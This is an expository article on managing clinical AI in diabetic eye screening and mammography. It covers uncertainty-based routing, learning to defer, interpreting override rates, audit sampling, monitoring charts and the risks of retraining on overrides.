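Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 eyes and the model grades 800 of them wrongly. The clinic sends the 2,000 eyes with the most uncertain grades to a senior reader, and these contain 400 of the errors. The other 400 errors are among the remaining 8,000 eyes, so the error rate there is 5%, compared with 8% for all 10,000. At two minutes per eye, the senior reader needs about 67 hours.

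The table extends the example to other thresholds. Its last column gives the error rate among only the eyes added since the row above.

| Eyes routed | Coverage | Errors routed | Error rate among the rest | Senior reading time | Error rate among the added eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 8.0% | 0 hours | – |
| 500 | 95% | 140 | 6.9% | 17 hours | 28% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 250 | 6.1% | 33 hours | 22% |
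| 2,000 | 80% | 400 | 5.0% | 67 hours | 15% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 580 | 3.7% | 133 hours | 9% |

Readers reach 140 errors in the first 17 hours but only 180 in the last 67 hours, which is barely better than if they chose eyes at random.

Reaching an error doesn't guarantee that the senior reader will correct it, and she can also change a right grade to a wrong one. Suppose she corrects 80% of the wrong grades she sees and spoils 5% of the right ones. Among the 2,000 routed eyes, she would correct 320 grades and spoil 80, so the clinic would end up with 240 fewer wrong grades, not 400. The benefit depends heavily on how many of the errors the uncertainty score captures:

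| Share of errors captured in 2,000 eyes | Errors left among 8,000 | Error rate among the 8,000 | Wrong grades avoided overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 672 | 8.4% | 9 |
| 20% (random choice) | 640 | 8.0% | 36 |
| 50% | 400 | 5.0% | 240 |
| 75% | 200 | 2.5% | 410 |
| 90% | 80 | 1.0% | 512 |

Entropy caught roughly 16% of missed cases when Mardhani moved a model from the Indian dataset to the Chinese one. At that rate, 67 hours of a senior reader's time would prevent nine wrong grades. Sulman and colleagues' best model was close to the 50% row.

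The same reasoning gives a rule for setting the threshold by cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an AI grade is wrong, $s$ the share of wrong grades the senior reader corrects and $w$ the share of right grades she spoils. If a wrong grade costs $C_E$ and a senior reading costs $C_R$, routing an eye is worthwhile when

$$C_E\,[\,p\,s-(1-p)\,w\,]>C_R$$

With 80% and 5%, the left side is negative whenever $p$ is below about 6%, so routing such eyes would do more harm than good even if the senior reader's readings were free. If a wrong grade costs as much as 20 readings, the clinic should route eyes with at least a 12% chance of a wrong grade, which means 2,000 eyes in the example. If it costs as much as 100 readings, the threshold falls to about 7% and the clinic should route 4,000. The formula assumes that the AI grade would otherwise stand. If an ordinary reader checks the unrouted eyes,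 that reader will correct some of the errors, which weakens the case for routing.

How much a wrong grade matters also depends on the mistake. A clinic could set a high penalty for missed proliferative disease and a low one for a healthy eye graded as non-proliferative, then add up the expected penalties for each eye. Islam and colleagues did something similar for the oedema threshold, varying the penalty for a missed case from 1 to 20 times that for a false alarm. The best cut-off stayed between 0.22 and 0.30. But at about 0.22 the model detected all 12 affected eyes, with one false alarm, so a higher penalty for missed cases couldn't change the result. With a larger test set that included some harder cases, the best cut-off would probably depend on the ratio of the penalties.

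Senior reading capacity, rather than costs, may determine the routing threshold. Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 eyes a week and routes 200 of them, but its senior reader has time to read only 120 in the four hours available each week. The queue grows by 80 eyes a week, and after ten weeks a new case waits nearly seven weeks. The clinic has to find more hours or raise the threshold until it routes only 12% of eyes.

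Capacity estimates that count only the routed eyes can also be too low. The 10,000 eyes belong to about 5,000 patients, and a senior reader will often want to see both eyes. If the 2,000 routed eyes all came from different patients, reading both eyes of each patient would take 133 hours. Arbitration adds more time, since the senior reader in the example disagrees with the AI grade on at least 400 eyes, though not all of those disagreements affect the referral.

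A clinic could instead send the senior reader images of the 120 eyes the model is least certain about each week. This keeps her hours predictable, but an eye that gets a senior reading in a quiet week might not get one in a busy week. A fixed uncertainty threshold applies the same standard to patients every week, and a sudden jump in the number of eyes sent to her may alert the clinic to a faulty camera.

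### Tests in breast screening

Nobody seems to have tested MultiRetNet's routing rule in a clinic, but breast screening has several large studies of related designs. In an early one, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a design they call decision referral. Their software gave each mammogram a cancer score from 0 to 1. It classified scores below one cut-off as normal and scores above a second, higher cut-off as suspicious, and left everything in between to the radiologist.

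The score measures risk, and scores in the middle range count as uncertain. With only two possible answers, this is close to routing on entropy. However, an entropy threshold always creates a band centred on 0.5, while Leibig and colleagues could set each end of the band separately. The table gives results for 82,851 exams from two screening sites whose images the developers had not used for training. Each setting consists of the target sensitivity for the lower cut-off and the target specificity for the upper one.

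| Reader | Exams correctly triaged as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, 95% and 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, 97% and 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, 99% and 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the middle setting beat both because the AI was very accurate on the exams it kept. But Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result and read the other exams exactly as they had before. The only cancers in their data were also ones that screening had found, so the simulation can't show how the design handles cancers that both human readers missed.

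Referring eyes whose probability falls between two cut-offs would suit macular oedema, because MultiRetNet gives oedema a separate probability that is not part of the entropy of the retinopathy grade. Of the 85 test eyes, 14 had an oedema probability above 0.10 but no higher than 0.90. If the software had left those 14 for a person, it would have classified the other 71 without an error. Results on new patients would probably be worse, since these cut-offs come from the same eyes.

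The decision-referral software later went into routine use in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study of 461,818 women. The software tagged low-scoring exams as normal. If a radiologist cleared a high-scoring exam, an alert showed her the suspicious region and asked her to reconsider. Two radiologists still read every exam, so the score did not change who read it.

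After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of those rejections were right.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, and some used it mainly for exams already tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, and their results held up in several checks. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote both this study and the 2022 simulation.

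PRAIM also shows how a reassuring label can affect the cases a clinic doesn't route. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Quick reading may be reasonable for easy exams, but radiologists found 20 cancers among those tagged as normal. If an eye clinic tells its ordinary readers that every case in their queue has low uncertainty, they may look less carefully for the errors that remain.

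The strongest trial evidence comes from MASAI in Sweden, which randomised 105,934 women. The trial used AI risk scores, according to Lund University. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. All women in the control group had two readers.

The MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance,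 but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI's software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. Routing on risk also means that cancers the software scores too low get fewer readers. In the comparison of software versions, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had one reader.

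A Spanish trial went further and excluded low-risk exams from human reading. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial applied this strategy and standard double reading to 31,301 women in parallel. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's article of the same title.

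The closest test of MultiRetNet's idea is a 2025 study by Verboom and colleagues, which used entropy to measure uncertainty. The dataset contained 41,469 screening exams, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI proposed a decision based on its cancer score, and its uncertainty determined whether that decision stood or two radiologists read the exam.

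With the best uncertainty measure, the strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, which Healthcare in Europe describes as similar to standard double reading. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports a 38% reduction in workload, so two radiologists would still have read about 62% of exams. Verboom told RSNA that further research, ideally a prospective trial, should measure how much reading time this would save. No prospective trial of routing by uncertainty seems to have appeared by October 2026.

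| Study | Design | What the routing used | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision referral (2022) | Simulation | Risk, with the middle range treated as uncertain | 63.0% of exams triaged |
| PRAIM (2025) | Observational, routine screening | Risk, with the middle range treated as uncertain | None planned; 56.7% if nobody read the exams tagged as normal |
| Verboom and colleagues (2025) | Test on a dataset | Uncertainty, after a risk score proposed the decision | 38% |
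| MASAI (2026) | Randomised trial | Risk | 44% |
| Spanish trial (2026) | Prospective paired trial | Risk | 63.6% |

The trials therefore support giving less human attention to low-risk mammograms, but they are only indirect evidence for sending high-entropy retinal images to a senior reader.

### Learning to defer

Entropy shows where the model is weak, but not whether a person would do better. Learning to defer also models the person's errors. In its simplest form, the software passes an image to a human reader when

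$$P(\text{reader right}\mid x)-c>P(\text{model right}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the software knows about the image, and $c$ is the cost of the reader's time, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it. An invented clinic might find the following:

| Probability of the AI grade | AI right | Senior reader right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 55% | 54% | Neither alone |
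| 0.60 to 0.85 | 74% | 88% | Senior reader |
| Above 0.85 | 95% | 92% | AI |

If the senior reader had time for only one group, routing on uncertainty would send her the first group, where she is no more accurate than the model. Learning to defer would send her the second, where she would improve accuracy by 14 points. The images in the first group may be too ambiguous for any single reader, so the clinic could have several people grade them, or it could refer those patients.

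Google DeepMind (2023) developed a system of this kind called CoDoC, which learns when to rely on an AI tool and when to defer to clinicians. It bases each decision on the AI's confidence score and the past accuracy of both the AI and the clinicians. On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15%, but with only three of the five commercial AI tools. No clinician acted on CoDoC's output in these hypothetical settings.

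*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for grading liver scarring, which shows why it can help to model the radiologist as well as the AI. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the AI was better at early scarring. Choosing between them case by case reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

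To build such a rule, an eye clinic needs the model's probabilities, the clinician's own grade and a reliable reference grade for each past image. The clinician must have recorded her grade before seeing the AI's, or the rule will be based on how closely she follows the AI instead of how well she grades unaided. The rule may also fail when staff change. The GPs in Navarre followed the software's referral proposals at such different rates that a rule based on the average GP might have suited none of them. A separate rule for each reader would solve this in principle, but few readers see enough diseased eyes for a stable estimate of their error rates.

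### What the second reader should see

England's eye screening programme already has a system for second opinions, which Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*. A primary grader reads every patient's photographs. A second grader, who can't see the first grade, reads every set with any sign of disease or an ungradable image, and 10% of the rest. If the two graders disagree, an arbitration grader, who can see both grades, makes the final decision.

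This system routes cases when readers disagree, which is direct evidence of doubt and doesn't depend on a model's probabilities. But two people have to read an image before anyone knows it is doubtful, so the programme can't detect disagreement in the 90% of apparently healthy cases that only one person reads.

Macdonald and colleagues also show a proposed pathway in which software replaces the primary grader. A case would go to arbitration if the software cleared a patient but the second grader found disease that needed referral. If the software flagged a patient and the second grader found nothing that needed referral, the patient would return to routine screening without a third opinion. This is reasonable if a flag means only that some retinopathy may be present, because mild disease doesn't need a referral. But if the software reported "proliferative", the second grader could overrule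 it alone. A programme that receives full AI grades could send those disagreements to arbitration.

Hiding the AI grade from the second grader prevents anchoring. Macdonald and colleagues warn that if human graders see the output of software with many false alarms, they could refer more healthy patients, and they want studies to measure this effect. Leibig and colleagues hid the AI's classification on referred exams. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, kept radiologists blind to an AI third reader and sent exams with high risk scores to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected them.

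A senior reader who arbitrates, however, needs to know what the disagreement is about. If the first reader marked a microaneurysm, a senior reader who can't see the mark may overlook the same tiny dot. It is probably best for her to lock her own grade, then see the AI grade, the first reading and any marks before making a final decision.

A senior reader who receives only doubtful cases knows that the model's uncertainty was high, which may also make her more likely to report disease. To reduce this bias, the clinic can add some ordinary cases to her queue without labelling them. Adding 20 for every 200 routed eyes would take her 40 minutes, and the clinic could also use her grades to estimate how many errors remain among ordinary cases.

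### Does seniority help?

The best evidence on seniority in retinal grading comes from *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists also graded the photographs.

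| Grader | Agreement with the consensus (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 0.80–0.84 |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 0.87 |
| Individual retina specialists | 0.82–0.91 |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 0.91 |

The specialists did slightly better, but the comparison favours them because the same three people formed the consensus. Even so, each specialist working alone detected only 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the group later judged moderate or worse. Their majority vote detected 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. These figures cover all the photographs, and the graders disagreed more often about eyes that needed referral.

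A senior reader's grade therefore shouldn't automatically settle a doubtful case. If she sees no disease in an eye to which the model assigns a 50% probability of disease, there is a real chance she has missed something. Adding a second reader of ordinary seniority might help more than replacing the first reader with a more expensive one, although Krause and colleagues did not test this on doubtful cases alone.

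Some causes of disagreement have simpler remedies. A retina specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of the differences, image artefacts 20%, and confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage 16%. Dust on a lens leaves the same mark on many patients' photographs, so a reader can often identify it by opening the previous patient's image. A clear written rule for telling microaneurysms from haemorrhages would help every grader, since the distinction can determine whether a case is graded "mild" or "moderate". The specialists found that many of their own disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

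Having a three-person panel grade every routed eye would take too much time. At two minutes per reading, three readings of 2,000 eyes would take 200 hours, before any discussion. A clinic could instead have one senior reader grade all the routed eyes, and hold a panel discussion only when her grade and the AI's lead to different referrals.

### A lower "override threshold"

The undefined "override threshold" that Islam and colleagues would lower for low-confidence cases could mean at least five things.

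| Possible meaning | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|
| The evidence a clinician needs before replacing the AI grade | She could change Eye C's grade more easily, for example without giving a reason |
| The entropy above which the software routes a case | None for Eye C, which is already above it; other eyes would join the queue |
| The probability of disease above which an eye counts as positive | More doubtful eyes would get a referral, including more healthy ones |
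| The confidence below which the software withholds its grade | The software would show more doubtful grades; it would withhold Eye C's at a limit of 0.50 but show it at 0.40 |
| The size of the disagreement that triggers arbitration | A difference of one grade would be enough, where it previously took two |

The first meaning fits best because the passage is about clinicians who disagree with the model. The fourth would do the opposite of what Islam and colleagues seem to want. A programmer working only from their sentence could build any of the five, so a clinic should specify the quantity and its value in the written rule.

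There is a good argument for making overrides easier on doubtful cases. Suppose the only question is whether to refer, and a clinician is right about 85% of eyes, whether or not the AI is right. On the ordinary path, where 5% of AI grades are wrong, she would disagree with the AI about 18.5% of eyes and be right in only 23% of those cases. Among routed eyes, where 20% of AI grades are wrong, she would be right in 59% of disagreements. She should therefore be more willing to override the AI on routed eyes than on ordinary ones.

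The argument holds only if she is just as accurate on doubtful eyes, which is unlikely if the images are ambiguous. If her accuracy falls to 70% on those eyes, she would be right in only 37% of the disagreements, and making overrides easier would add errors. A clinic can check this by comparing locked first grades with reference grades, separately for routed and unrouted eyes.

The direction of the senior reader's change also matters. Upgrading a doubtful eye may lead to an unnecessary appointment, while downgrading one may leave serious disease untreated for a year. The clinic could therefore require a second reader only for downgrades. For Eye C, one senior reader could refer the patient on her own authority, but two readers would have to agree before sending the patient back to annual screening.

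## What override records reveal about the model and its users

The override rate is the share of AI grades that clinicians replace or reject. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists it among the measures to track after a hospital starts using a model. The rate is easy to calculate from an audit record, but on its own it doesn't show whether patients are getting more accurate grades. If a clinic makes it easier to override doubtful AI grades, clinicians will probably do so more often, and the rate will rise whether the extra overrides correct errors or add them.

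### Two clinics with the same rate

Hillside and Riverside are invented clinics that each use AI to grade 1,000 eyes. At both clinics, 100 of the AI grades are wrong.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI grades overridden | 60 | 20 |
| Right AI grades overridden | 45 | 85 |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong AI grades accepted | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong final grades | 85 | 165 |

Each clinic would have had 100 errors if it had accepted every AI grade. The two clinics had identical override rates, but Hillside's clinicians removed 15 errors while Riverside's added 65.

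The table assumes that a clinician who overrides a wrong grade always enters the right one. She could instead enter another wrong grade, for example by changing "no retinopathy" to "non-proliferative" for an eye with proliferative retinopathy. If that happened in 10 of Hillside's 60 cases, the clinic would have 95 errors instead of 85.

Under the table's assumption, the number of wrong final grades is $E-C+W$, where $E$ is the number of wrong AI grades, $C$ the number of correct overrides and $W$ the number of wrong ones. The override rate depends only on $C+W$, so a clinic with 100 wrong AI grades and 105 overrides could have anywhere from 5 to 205 wrong final grades.

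For the same reason, a clinic shouldn't set a target for its override rate. If clinicians stopped overriding altogether, Riverside would have 65 fewer errors and Hillside 15 more.

### Auditing the agreements

Telling the clinics apart requires checking which overrides were right. For each clinic's 105 disputed eyes, an independent reader could decide which grade was right without knowing which came from the AI. She would find that 57% of Hillside's overrides were correct, compared with 19% of Riverside's. But because she would review only overrides, she would miss the wrong AI grades that clinicians accepted (40 at Hillside and 80 at Riverside).

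Following up patients reveals some of the errors that the clinician and the AI both made, but it can take a year or more. So the clinic also needs to regrade a random sample of the eyes on which the two agreed.

It can then estimate its total number of wrong final grades:

$$\hat E=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of eyes in group $h$, $n_h$ is the number that an auditor regrades, and $x_h$ is the number of regraded eyes whose final grade was wrong. Suppose Hillside's auditor regrades all 105 overrides and finds 45 wrong final grades. She also regrades 200 of the 895 acceptances and finds 9. The estimate is 45 + 895 × 9/200, or about 85 wrong final grades.

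The clinic can also use this audit to estimate the model's errors. Adding the 60 correct overrides to the estimated 40 errors that clinicians accepted gives about 100 wrong AI grades, a total the clinic could not have learned from its overrides alone.

With a sample of 200, the 95% range for Hillside's total is roughly 63 to 108. If Riverside's auditor found 18 errors in a sample the same size, Riverside's estimated total would be 166, with a range of 134 to 197. These ranges don't overlap, so the audit is large enough to distinguish the two clinics' totals. The audit requires 305 readings per clinic, or about ten hours at two minutes each.

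A clinic may want to sample more heavily where it expects errors, but it then has to weight the groups as the formula does. Suppose Hillside's acceptances consist of 700 grades of "no retinopathy" and 195 grades of disease. The auditor regrades 100 from each group and finds 2 errors in the first and 13 in the second. The weighted estimate is 700 × 0.02 + 195 × 0.13, or about 39 errors. If she pooled the two samples, she would get an error rate of 7.5% and an estimate of 67 errors, which is too high because disease grades make up half of her sample but only 22% of the acceptances.

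*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI errors, shows how to make such a sample reproducible. The researchers store the size of each group, the number sampled, the random seeds and the final list. Annotators can write their own correction before they see one drafted by a model. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors so that the researchers could measure agreement between annotators.

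If an auditor regrades 200 accepted "no retinopathy" grades and finds no missed disease, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by the sample size). In a programme with 20,000 such grades, that would be 300 eyes with missed disease.

The auditor can also make the same mistake as the clinician and the model. In the study by Krause and colleagues, even retina specialists missed disease when they graded alone. Two or three auditors would be better than one for accepted "no retinopathy" grades, where a shared mistake does the most harm.

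### From 87.64% to 33.29% without a clinician

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that its framework cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, but it defines an "override" as a score below a threshold. No clinician reviewed the outputs, although the paper states that clinicians rejected some kinds of output more often than others.

Yu and colleagues took the records of 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital and had a general-purpose language model, Qwen 2.5, produce a diagnosis for each. The model also rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained itself. A formula then combined three numbers:

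$$S=w_c S_{\text{conf}}+w_s S_{\text{sim}}+w_l S_{\text{len}}$$

$S_{\text{conf}}$ is the model's stated confidence, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1. $S_{\text{sim}}$ measures how closely the AI diagnosis resembles the diagnosis in the hospital's records. $S_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. The weights and the threshold depend on how the model rated its own explanation.

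Suppose a diagnosis has a confidence score of 0.75, the full length score and a similarity of 0.10, the lowest the framework allows.

| Model's rating of its explanation | Weights for confidence, similarity and length | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.605 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.580 | 0.65 | Overridden |
| Low | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.70 | Overridden |

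A diagnosis that barely resembles the recorded one can therefore pass because the model thinks it explained itself well.

Some of the paper's main findings also follow from the formula itself, because its score includes stated confidence. The formula overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with a stated confidence of 70–79% and only 1.7% of those at 90–99%. These figures aren't evidence that clinicians trust confident outputs more.

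The starting override rate of 87.64% came from an earlier version of the framework. After Yu and colleagues adjusted it, the number of accepted diagnoses rose from about 830 to 4,462, but they don't report how many of the additional 3,600 or so were correct. The lower override rate isn't evidence that they were, since setting every threshold to zero would have cut it to 0%. Yu and colleagues say they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when tuning the thresholds, which is sensible, but readers can't tell how well this worked without a count of wrong acceptances.

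The study therefore isn't evidence of better decisions, or even of more agreement between clinicians and AI. A hospital also couldn't use the formula as tested while a doctor was still working out the diagnosis, because the similarity score requires the recorded answer. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the framework's overrides with physicians' overrides.

### Oral screening in Taiwan

Specialists reviewed the AI's output in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Trained non-specialists photographed the mouths of 602 people in eastern Taiwan. The software marked lesions green, yellow or red, with red meaning that the person needed a specialist. Three oral and maxillofacial specialists then independently examined all 4,283 usable images and settled their disagreements in a meeting.

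The software gave 68 red flags, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high-risk lesions. They also found four high-risk lesions that the software had not marked red. It had marked one yellow and one green, and had missed the other two. Its sensitivity for high-risk lesions was 75% (12 of 16), with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 90%.

The specialists found the four missed lesions only because they searched every image. If they had reviewed only the red flags, their records would have shown 56 rejected flags and no missed lesions. The developer might then have concluded that the software was too cautious and raised its threshold, which could have caused it to miss more high-risk lesions.

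The three specialists disagreed with one another about 112 lesions before their meeting. This is not a count of overrides, but the software did much worse on the disputed lesions. When all three specialists initially classified a lesion alike, 10 of 22 red flags were right (45.5%), compared with only 2 of the other 46. A clinic that audited only the images on which its experts agreed at once would greatly overestimate how often its software's red flags were right.

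The specialists could see the AI's output while they worked, which may have led them to agree with it too often. If so, the software's true sensitivity could be lower than 75%, and some of the 12 confirmed flags could be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that they did not routinely confirm the results with biopsies. They also excluded 533 images of inadequate quality, so the study can't show how many lesions those images contained. An eye clinic should hide both the AI grade and the clinician's grade from its auditors.

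### Spotting faults from reason codes

Audits and outcomes take too long to reveal a problem such as a dirty camera lens. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after launch, gives the example of a sepsis model, for which confirmed diagnoses typically arrive after days or weeks. Alert rates and the time staff take to act on alerts can be measured without those diagnoses. In eye screening, reason codes can serve as a similar early warning.

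A control chart helps a clinic decide whether a rise in a code is more than chance. Suppose that over several stable months, clinicians used the code "image unreadable" for 2% of the eyes photographed with each of two cameras, and that each camera photographs 400 eyes a week. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

$$\text{upper limit}=\bar p+3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

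With $\bar p$ = 0.02 and $n$ = 400, the limit is 4.1%, or 16.4 eyes a week.

| Week | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Upper limit | 16.4 | 16.4 | 27.9 |

In week 4, Camera 2 is above its limit, and a technician should inspect the camera. The combined total stays just below its own limit, so a clinic that charted only the total would miss the problem.

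The chart should show each reason code as a percentage of all eyes photographed, not of overrides. If a model update halves the number of missed lesions, "image unreadable" will make up a larger share of overrides even though the cameras haven't changed.

More charts also mean more false alarms. With these numbers, a camera that is working properly would cross its limit by chance in roughly one week out of 300. If a clinic charted nine codes for each of four cameras and every chart behaved like this one, it would get a false alarm about every two months. That rate is tolerable if checking an alarm takes a few minutes. A separate chart for every combination of code, camera, reader and model version would produce far more false alarms.

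Small, persistent changes can stay below the limit for months, so a common extra rule is to investigate after eight weeks in a row above the average. This could reveal problems such as dust slowly building up on a lens.

The pattern of the change suggests where to look:

| Change in the reason codes | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| More "no lesion, or a look-alike" on one camera | Dust or a reflection | See whether the marks fall in the same place on different patients' images |
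| More "different severity" at every site after an update | The new version draws the line between grades differently | Run the old version on the same images |
| More "missed lesion" from one reader | She finds disease that others overlook, or she reports too much | Have someone regrade her cases and her colleagues' without knowing who read them |
| More "different referral rule" at one site | New staff or a new local guideline | Compare the site's rule with the software's |
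| Fewer overrides of every kind | A better model, or readers who have stopped checking | Regrade a sample of agreements |

A change of staff can look like a change in the model. If two GPs as different as those in Navarre swapped shifts, the override rate on each shift would change greatly, even with the same software and patients. A clinic should compare each reader's override rate with their earlier rate before concluding that the model has changed.

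*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that collects most of what these charts need. Readers agree or disagree with each output, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. The platform logs the model version every time. A new model first runs in silent mode, processing current patients' images without showing anyone the results. An eye clinic could use silent mode to compare an updated model with the old one before the update influences any reader.

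### Retraining on overrides

An override gives the developer an image, the model's grade and a clinician's replacement grade. A model trained on the replacements would learn many of the clinicians' mistakes, because 45 of Hillside's 105 replacements are wrong (43%), and so are 85 of Riverside's (81%).

Using every final grade doesn't solve the problem. If a model learned to reproduce Riverside's final grades perfectly, it would make 165 errors per 1,000 eyes instead of 100. Random errors may partly cancel out over thousands of images, but consistent ones, such as dismissing microaneurysms as dust, would not.

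Missing labels create a subtler problem, which researchers call selective labels. A clinic learns whether an eye has disease mainly when someone refers the patient, and that decision depends partly on the AI grade. Suppose 100 eyes have disease, the model finds 80 of them and clinicians catch another 5. An ophthalmologist examines those 85 eyes and confirms the disease. Nobody refers the other 15, and the clinic records them as healthy. From these records, the model's sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 85 (94%), when it is really 80%.

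If the developer then trains on the records, the next version will learn to grade eyes like the 15 missed ones as healthy. It will probably give "no retinopathy" a higher probability for similar eyes, so the entropy of its predictions will fall and the routing rule will be less likely to send those eyes to a senior reader. Clinicians may also question a grade less when the model reports higher confidence. Through this feedback loop, the override rate would fall with each version while the same disease went undetected, and the developer could easily mistake the lower rate for progress.

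The audit sample is a much better source of training labels, because the auditor regrades eyes whether or not anyone disagreed about them. Hillside sampled 200 of its 895 acceptances, so each sampled acceptance represents about 4.5 acceptances, and the developer should give it 4.5 times the weight of an override. Clinicians' locked first grades are another option, but they contain the clinicians' own errors.

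The developer should keep the images of both eyes from some of the audited patients out of training, and use them to compare the new version with the old one.

Most AI medical devices don't learn from overrides automatically. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden says in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* ("Artificial intelligence in hospitals") that most are locked after approval and that any improvement requires retraining and validation. Newsbeast describes AEGIS, a framework Abtahi and his colleagues published in October 2026. AEGIS uses rules set in advance to approve a new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can warn that the version already in use needs attention. Keeping the alarm separate from the approval decision is useful because a retrained model can be better than the old one and still not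 be good enough for patients. But the rules can't protect patients if the test labels come from the same distorted records as the training labels.

### Oversight after launch

There is little published evidence that hospitals check their AI systems this carefully. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch.

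Yesil's article, published on 26 November, doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism. Nothing in the article links the review to El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of monitoring and oversight published in July. The finding also covers only what the studies reported, and a paper about developing and launching a model may not mention a committee that meets every month afterwards. Yesil therefore goes too far in saying that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

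Other sources suggest that the gap may be widespread. About a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy. It also cites models whose area under the curve fell from 0.95 to 0.70 after launch.

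The only figures on overrides themselves come from a weaker source, a market-research press release. In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), 84% of respondents said their organisations did not capture overrides consistently, and 75% reported no routine monitoring of drift or performance. If the first figure is even roughly right, most hospitals couldn't calculate a reliable override rate or analyse the reasons for overrides.

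Regulatory clearance doesn't mean a device has been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

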